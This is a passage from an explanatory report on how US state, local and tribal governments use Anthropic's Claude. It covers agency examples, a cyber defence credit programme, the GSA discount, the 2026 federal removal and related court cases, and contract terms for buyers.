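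The most dramatic example is a ransomware attack, in which criminals lock an organisation's files and demand payment. A state's chief information officer said that the team responded in 8 minutes with Claude's help, instead of the usual two to three days, which would be at least 360 times as fast. This is believable if "responded" means that staff worked out what was happening and cut off the affected computers, but much harder to believe if it means that they restored the locked systems. To check the claim, an outsider would need the incident log, showing when staff received the alert, contained the attack and restored services. The same times for earlier attacks would show whether "two to three days" is a fair comparison.

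In the second case, a state developer moved nearly 900 API methods (operations that one program can request from another) to a new framework in two days, on a project planned to take a month. That is about one method a minute over two eight-hour days, which is too fast for a person to have reviewed each one carefully. The quality of the result therefore depends on automated tests or on a later review that the two days may not include. The state's code history would show when the work was finished, and its fault reports would show how much of it needed fixing. It would also help to know who made the one-month estimate, and when.

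In the third, more modest example, a state IT director used Claude Code to document 12 repositories (collections of code) from old systems. Claude Code mapped 467 database tables and flagged 27 risks. Old government software often outlasts the people who wrote it, so accurate documentation could be very useful. But those numbers measure only how much Claude produced, not its accuracy. A programmer who knows the systems could check a sample of the tables and sort the 27 risks into real problems and false alarms.

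If Anthropic named the states, journalists and residents could request many of these documents under public-records laws, although a state might withhold details of a cyberattack. Until it does, the examples are useful mainly as ideas for what to try.

### The cyber defence programme

In June 2026, Anthropic launched a programme to help state, local, tribal and territorial governments find and fix security flaws. It set aside up to $15 million in Claude credits, according to StateScoop's *Anthropic launches $15M cyber defense program*. Smaller governments can apply for up to $100,000 each. Anthropic may also admit large local bodies, including special districts that support power, water, transit and ports. Members work in groups and get weekly training from Anthropic's technical staff, along with ready-made instructions for common security tasks.

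Anthropic capped the group at 100 members, according to GovTech's *Anthropic Offers States $100K in Credits to Test Mythos* (2026). The headline is probably wrong to name Mythos, because StateScoop reported that members use publicly available models, such as Claude Opus 4.8. StateScoop also reported that the programme is separate from Project Glasswing, through which Anthropic gives selected organisations access to Mythos.

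California and Texas joined first. By October, Anthropic said that more than half the states had "participated", along with some of the largest localities, which it didn't name. That means at least 26 states, the widest reported state use of Claude.

The number of states that took part is somewhat uncertain. Anthropic's October announcement with GSA supports its claim about the states by linking to the page for the Cyber Mission, a broader security effort that Anthropic (2026) announced on 8 October. But CyberScoop's *Anthropic rolls out program for 'long-term commitment' to secure critical infrastructure* (2026) reported that Anthropic had "offered" models and technical support to more than half the states, and a state can receive an offer without using it. Both descriptions may be accurate, but only the one in the GSA announcement shows that the states took part.

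Joining the programme also doesn't mean that a state has bought Claude. Anthropic gives the credits away, so a state can join without choosing Claude over a rival or finding money in its budget. Access may be limited to a security team. The credits can also last a long time. The Texas county in the earlier ordering example would take 20 months to use $100,000 worth of tokens at list price.

If Anthropic counts programme members among its 500 organisations, they could make up to a fifth of the total when all 100 places are filled. Some members probably also pay for Claude outside the programme, as California's agencies can.

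The programme could still lead to purchases. Members learn to use Claude and may build it into their security work, so when the credits run out they will have to pay, switch to another tool or stop. The 40% discount would make paying easier. But StateScoop noted that the programme launched while states and cities were struggling to replace cancelled federal cybersecurity funding, so some members may have joined because they couldn't afford to buy anything.

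There is little public evidence of results. According to Anthropic, one unnamed state's security team found more than 40 vulnerabilities in its systems within hours. It is unclear how many were serious or how many the state has fixed. The number fixed matters because finding flaws is now easier than fixing them. In its Cyber Mission announcement, Anthropic acknowledged that the Glasswing partners had found many vulnerabilities but had not yet reduced cyber risk enough.

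The officials who spoke for the first two states were hopeful but didn't claim results. TJ White, chief of Texas Cyber Command, said there "remains a lot of uncertainty" about how mature AI will affect cybersecurity. Vitaliy Panych, California's chief information security officer, described the work as a way to "test and validate what's possible".

### California

California was using Claude before it negotiated a statewide discount in June 2026. StateScoop's *California agencies get access to Anthropic’s AI tools at half price* reports that the state used Claude to develop Poppy, an AI assistant for state employees that it began testing in September 2025. The state also used Claude to help run Engaged California, an online forum where residents discuss policy. The June agreement replaced "a patchwork of individual agency experiments", according to The Next Web's *California gives all state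 agencies access to Claude at half price* (2026).

When it announced the agreement on 29 June, the Office of Governor Gavin Newsom named four state bodies that were using Claude:

- The Department of Motor Vehicles uses it to improve customer service and shorten waits.
- The Department of Health Care Services, the country's largest Medicaid agency, uses it in internal work that supports people on Medicaid.
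- The Department of Technology and the Office of Emergency Services use Claude Security and Claude Code to find, rank and patch flaws in state software.

None of these descriptions gives a number of users or a result. It isn't clear whether motorists at the DMV use Claude themselves or only staff do. The security work may overlap with Anthropic's cyber defence programme, so free credits could be paying for some of it.

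Six weeks later, the state still had published no figures for Claude. The Office of Governor Gavin Newsom's *California’s latest efficiency wins include access to life-saving heat tools* (2026) repeated the list of uses almost unchanged. But it also reported that 15,000 taxpayers had used a new sales-tax form, and that a shared hiring process had cut the time spent screening and interviewing applicants by 75%. Since California publishes good results for other projects, the lack of any for Claude suggests that in August the state had not yet measured them or didn't think they were worth publicizing.

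California plans to evaluate each use of Claude separately under its AI policies, StateScoop reported, and agencies remain responsible for accuracy and privacy. If the state publishes those evaluations, they could eventually provide the missing evidence about results.

**Objections.** No union complaint or audit directed at California's use of Claude has come to light. Unions have objected to AI at work more generally, and on 30 September Newsom signed several bills that limit its use, including in patient care and in firing people. The unions got only some of what they demanded (CalMatters, *On AI, Newsom gives labor only some of what it demanded*, 2026). State officials seem aware of the concern. The California Department of Technology stressed in its July announcement that Claude would assist employees and not replace them.

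Cities and counties in California have been able to get the state's discount on Claude since June, but neither the state nor Anthropic has publicly named one that took it. OpenAI announced a similar statewide agreement on 4 December in *Expanding AI access for California's public servants*, so an agency that hadn't yet chosen Claude can get ChatGPT instead.

### Maryland and other users

Maryland has the most ambitious published plans. In June 2025 it launched a Claude-based chatbot that answers questions in two languages about SUN Bucks, a summer food benefit for children. The figure of more than 600,000 Marylanders in Anthropic's announcement of a wider partnership with the state counts people who receive the benefit, not people who have used the chatbot. Anthropic says the chatbot has reduced calls to the state's call centre but doesn't say by how much.

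Under the wider partnership, announced later in 2025, Maryland planned an assistant to help residents apply for food aid, Medicaid and cash assistance. It would also point them to other programmes they might qualify for.

Maryland processes more than 150,000 applicants' documents a month by hand, and caseworkers would use Claude to help check them. If Claude saved one minute on each document, caseworkers would gain about 2,500 hours a month. If it misread 1% of them and nobody noticed, 1,500 errors a month would go uncorrected, and some families could lose benefits. A useful report from Maryland would therefore have to cover errors as well as speed. The state's plans are about a year old, and no such report appears to be public.

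The District of Columbia's Department of Health was using Claude for consumers by August 2025, according to an Anthropic statement reported in PYMNTS's *Anthropic Offers Claude to US Government Workers for $1*. The statement, as PYMNTS relayed it, included no results or number of users.

State and county caseworkers may also get Claude through a nonprofit. In May 2026, Code for America (2026) announced that it was working with Anthropic on a tool to answer caseworkers' questions about SNAP, the main federal food-aid programme. The answers would draw on federal, state and county policies, which change often and don't always match. Code for America described a pilot but didn't name the states or counties involved.

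Results are also scarce for other AI tools. A week before that announcement, Code for America found that states were rapidly starting low-risk AI pilots but hadn't worked out how to measure their effects, according to Axios' *AI use booms in states, with mixed results* (2026). Code for America ranked Utah, Maryland and Texas among the leading states on AI. Axios added that AI may increase staff workloads in the short term.

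No city, county or tribal government is known by name to use Claude. Some almost certainly use it, since Anthropic says its 500 organisations include local governments and its cyber defence programme includes large localities. But a mayor or tribal council that wants to talk to a similar government about its experience will probably have to ask Anthropic or Carahsoft for an introduction.

### Orders under the October agreement

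No state, local, tribal or territorial order under the October agreement had become public by 5 December 2026. Neither Anthropic's announcement nor GSA's ordering page names a non-federal buyer.

This isn't strong evidence of low demand. The agreement was less than six weeks old, and a government that started looking into it on the first day could easily still have been waiting for its lawyers or council. Most states were also in a budget year that began in July, before they knew about the discount.

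There may be orders that haven't been publicized. A town that buys Claude for five employees has no reason to issue a press release, and the purchase might appear only as a line in its monthly accounts. GSA has published a yearly total for non-federal purchases from the Schedule, but such a total wouldn't show which orders were for Claude.

The best evidence of an order under the October agreement would be a purchase order or council record that cites the Schedule contract and shows the 40% discount. A direct purchase from Anthropic would have no Schedule number, so the record would need to mention the agreement or its discount. A new Claude contract in November wouldn't be enough by itself, because a California city could have used the state's discount and a Texas agency could have ordered from the Texas contract.

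Utah is likely to be an early buyer because its technology leaders already want Claude Code for developers across the state. Members of the cyber defence programme may also buy access as their free credits run out.

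## What could end the discount or interrupt access?

The discount is due to end on 31 January 2029, but the federal government could stop new purchases through GSA before then. GSA removed Claude from the Schedule for about a month in early 2026. If that happened again, a city with an order in place would probably keep Claude, while a city still negotiating one would need another contract. This isn't certain, because GSA has not publicly explained what the removal meant for state and local buyers.

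### The February removal

The dispute began over military use of Claude. The Pentagon wanted to be able to use it for any lawful purpose. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept those on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. On 27 February, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately, but gave the Pentagon and some others six months to phase it out.

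GSA announced the same day that it was removing Anthropic from the MAS and from USAi.gov, its site for testing AI models. In that announcement, GSA didn't address orders that state and local bodies had already placed.

Some federal employees lost access to Claude within hours. The government's personnel office blocked it that day, and the Department of Veterans Affairs suspended Claude for Government four days later, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The federal instructions didn't apply to states or cities, but they show how little warning a user may get.

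On 26 March, Judge Rita Lin of the California court barred the agencies from carrying out the president's directive while Anthropic's lawsuit continued. GSA then withdrew its announcement and returned Claude to the Schedule.

GSA doesn't have to keep Claude available. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Preliminary Injunction Order* (2026) left agencies free to take any lawful action they could have taken before the directive.

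### Where the court cases stand

Anthropic is fighting two cases because the Pentagon declared it a supply-chain risk under two different laws.

| | California case | Washington, D.C. case |
|---|---|---|
| What Anthropic challenged | The president's directive, agencies' responses to it, and one Pentagon risk designation | The Pentagon's other risk designation |
| Latest ruling | 27 August, mostly for Anthropic | 25 September, for the Pentagon |
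| What happens next | Appeal of the March order on hold | Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear the case |
| Effect on state and local buyers | GSA can't enforce the February removal | Mainly affects those doing work for the Pentagon |

In August, Lin ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism and had given it no proper chance to respond. MeriTalk reported that GSA was one of eight agencies besides the Pentagon whose orders to stop using Anthropic she found unlawful. She also granted a permanent injunction. It is unclear whether the government has appealed.

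After Lin's ruling, agencies can still lawfully end their contracts with Anthropic. She also rejected Anthropic's separate claim that the president had exceeded his constitutional powers, because the company hadn't proved it. GSA might therefore win in court if it removed Claude again for a better reason and followed the proper steps.

The Pentagon won the other case, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). The D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, voted two to one to uphold the Pentagon's decision to exclude Claude under a 2018 law on supply-chain security. The majority accepted that Anthropic's restrictions on Claude could leave the Pentagon unsure whether the model would work when needed.

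The exclusion has stayed in force during the case because the court refused in April to suspend it, according to the legal newsletter Executive Functions. Anthropic asked for a rehearing on 13 October. *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (Morse, 2026) says the full court will probably agree to one because it has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

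The 2018 law covers a federal agency's own contracts and the subcontracts for its work, so the Pentagon's exclusion doesn't stop a city from buying Claude for city business. A public university with Pentagon research contracts has to be more careful. Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors* reports that lawyers at Blank Rome suggested contractors consider whether to stop using Anthropic products entirely. A university could probably keep using Claude for admissions if it didn't use Claude on its Pentagon projects, but it should check those projects' contracts first.

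The law applies to agencies beyond the Pentagon, so GSA could in principle use it to exclude Claude from its own contracts. The head of GSA would have to find in writing that this was necessary for national security and that no less intrusive measure was reasonably available. GSA would normally also have to give Anthropic notice and a chance to respond.

There is no public sign that GSA plans to do this. It announced the October agreement a month after the Pentagon's court victory, and Wilkinson reported that Anthropic's relations with other parts of the federal government appeared solid.

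### What another removal would do to a city's order

The effect would depend on how the city had bought Claude:

| Contract | Order already placed | New orders |
|---|---|---|
| GSA Schedule | Probably survives | Blocked |
| Direct contract with Anthropic | Should survive | Still possible, but perhaps without the discount |
| State contract based on GSA's | Probably survives | Depends on whether the state contract follows GSA's changes |
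| State contract independent of GSA's | Should survive | Still possible |

**GSA Schedule.** An accepted order is a separate contract between the city and the reseller, so removing Claude from the Schedule should stop new orders without cancelling existing ones. It is less clear whether the city could renew an existing order or add money to it. If the Texas county in the earlier example reached its $36,000 limit after nine months, the reseller might have to treat any increase as a new order and refuse it.

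A longer order would reduce that risk. The October agreement has no minimum spend, so a city could ask for an order that runs until January 2029 with an annual spending limit, if its budget rules allow.

A reseller might also stop supplying Claude to protect its federal business. After the February directive, one of Anthropic's partners switched to a rival model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration, and more than a hundred business customers contacted Anthropic with concerns. A city could sue a reseller that broke its contract, but a lawsuit wouldn't quickly restore access.

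A direct contract with Anthropic doesn't depend on the Schedule, but the discount might if the contract only refers to the GSA agreement. A city would be safer with the discounted price written into its contract.

**Cloud providers and Palantir.** Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's February order barred companies that do business with the military from "any commercial activity" with Anthropic. Amazon, Google and Palantir all work for the military, so the order, taken literally, could have cut off Claude on Bedrock and Vertex AI, as well as Claude for Government, whatever contract a city had. Judge Lin ruled that Hegseth had no authority to impose such a ban, so this risk is now much lower.

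GSA didn't say in February whether the removal affected Claude's FedRAMP authorisations. If Claude lost one because of a future dispute, a police or tax agency that needed it could have a valid contract for a product it was no longer allowed to use.

California's June agreement is the best evidence that a state can buy Claude during a federal dispute. The Pentagon's exclusion was in force at the time, but the state's technology director, Chris Given, said the risk designation "just didn't come up" in the negotiations, The Next Web reported.

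California was only a partial test, because GSA had already returned Claude to the Schedule. California is also Anthropic's home state and a very large customer. A small city might find it harder to negotiate a separate contract during a removal.

### What happens in January 2029?

If nothing replaces the discount, token prices will rise by two-thirds, even if Anthropic's list prices stay the same. The Texas county's yearly token bill would rise from $36,000 to $60,000. The monthly token bill for the city with 200 light users and ten developers would rise from $3,612 to $6,020.

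The city shouldn't lose access just because the discount ends, but the terms of the order may end its access, as they did under the $1 offer.

A city that plans to stop using Claude Enterprise should export its conversations and files while its accounts still work, because its public-records duties will continue after they close. If the city uses Claude for Government, it should check that staff can open the locally stored history without an active account.

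Software connected to Claude would take more work to replace. If a benefits agency had built a tool that used the Claude API to check applications for missing documents, the tool would stop working when access ended. To move it to another company's model, the agency would have to change the code, adapt the instructions and test the new version on old applications. The new model might overlook missing documents that Claude would have caught, so the agency should start testing well before the end of 2028.

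### Does a discount make it harder to leave?

Employees' habits may be harder to change than the software. Tillipman, the procurement law expert, said in an August webinar that most people stay with a tool because moving is "such a pain". She said she would weep if she had to destroy her Claude account and the projects in it, FedScoop reported. Taking a tool away can also push staff towards unapproved ones. In a Thomson Reuters study, 27% of government professionals said they used AI tools that their organisation hadn't sanctioned.

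Losing the October discount would be less of a price shock than losing the $1 offer, because states and cities already pay 60% of the full token price. But a city that has trained its staff on Claude and built software around it could depend on it as much as a federal agency that paid $1.

Ask Sage, the small AI company that challenged the $1 offer for Claude, similarly told GAO in 2025 that the price was inconsistent with commercial practice, risked locking agencies in and would hinder future competition, according to GAO's *Ask Sage, Inc* (2025). Ask Sage also protested OpenAI's $1 deal and Google's 47-cent deal. Washington Technology's *Ask Sage protests a third OneGov AI agreement* (2025) lists federal security requirements among the company's objections.

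GAO dismissed the protests over the OpenAI and Claude deals on the same day, without deciding whether the prices would lock agencies in. The outcome of the Google protest is unclear. Ask Sage had a commercial interest in stopping its rivals' deals, but the dismissals don't show that its warning was wrong.

GSA has responded to worries about expiry by saying it will renew agreements "where appropriate" and work to maintain access to critical tools. It has so far done so for Claude. In August, a GSA official said some manufacturers had already agreed to extend their offers, FedScoop reported.

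However, it gave buyers only 13 days' notice before the $1 offer's September deadline and four days' notice before the October deadline. A city council that meets once a month might have had no chance to vote on the new price.

The lack of a minimum commitment is a more dependable protection. A city can reduce its use of Claude at any time, or try ChatGPT alongside it, without paying for unused tokens. If it stopped using Claude, it would still have to retrain staff and replace any connected software.

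### Contract terms to ask for

A buyer has the most bargaining power before it places its first order. Tillipman advises federal agencies to secure good terms and "build the capacity to walk away" while they still have leverage, and the same advice makes sense for a city.

The city should ask for the 40% discount to cover all tokens used under its order, including those used after January 2029. If the seller refuses, the city could ask for a limit on the price increase. With a 10% limit, the county's $36,000 token bill would rise to no more than $39,600 for the same use.

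The city should also ask for at least six months' notice before the price rises or the service ends, the same amount of time the president gave the Pentagon to phase out Claude. The contract should state that removal from the Schedule doesn't cancel the order and that the seller must keep supplying Claude unless the law forbids it.

The contract should let the city export its conversations, uploaded files, settings and audit logs in formats that other software can read. The city could ask for 90 days to retrieve them after the service ends, followed by written confirmation that the seller and Anthropic have deleted their copies.

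To stay free to change suppliers, the city should have the right to end the order without a fee and move to another reseller. It should also ask for a refund of unused prepaid credits, because the promise of no minimum spend doesn't guarantee one.

A town buying Claude for five employees may have to accept the seller's standard terms. It can still limit its losses by buying credits in small amounts and keeping copies of important work outside Claude.
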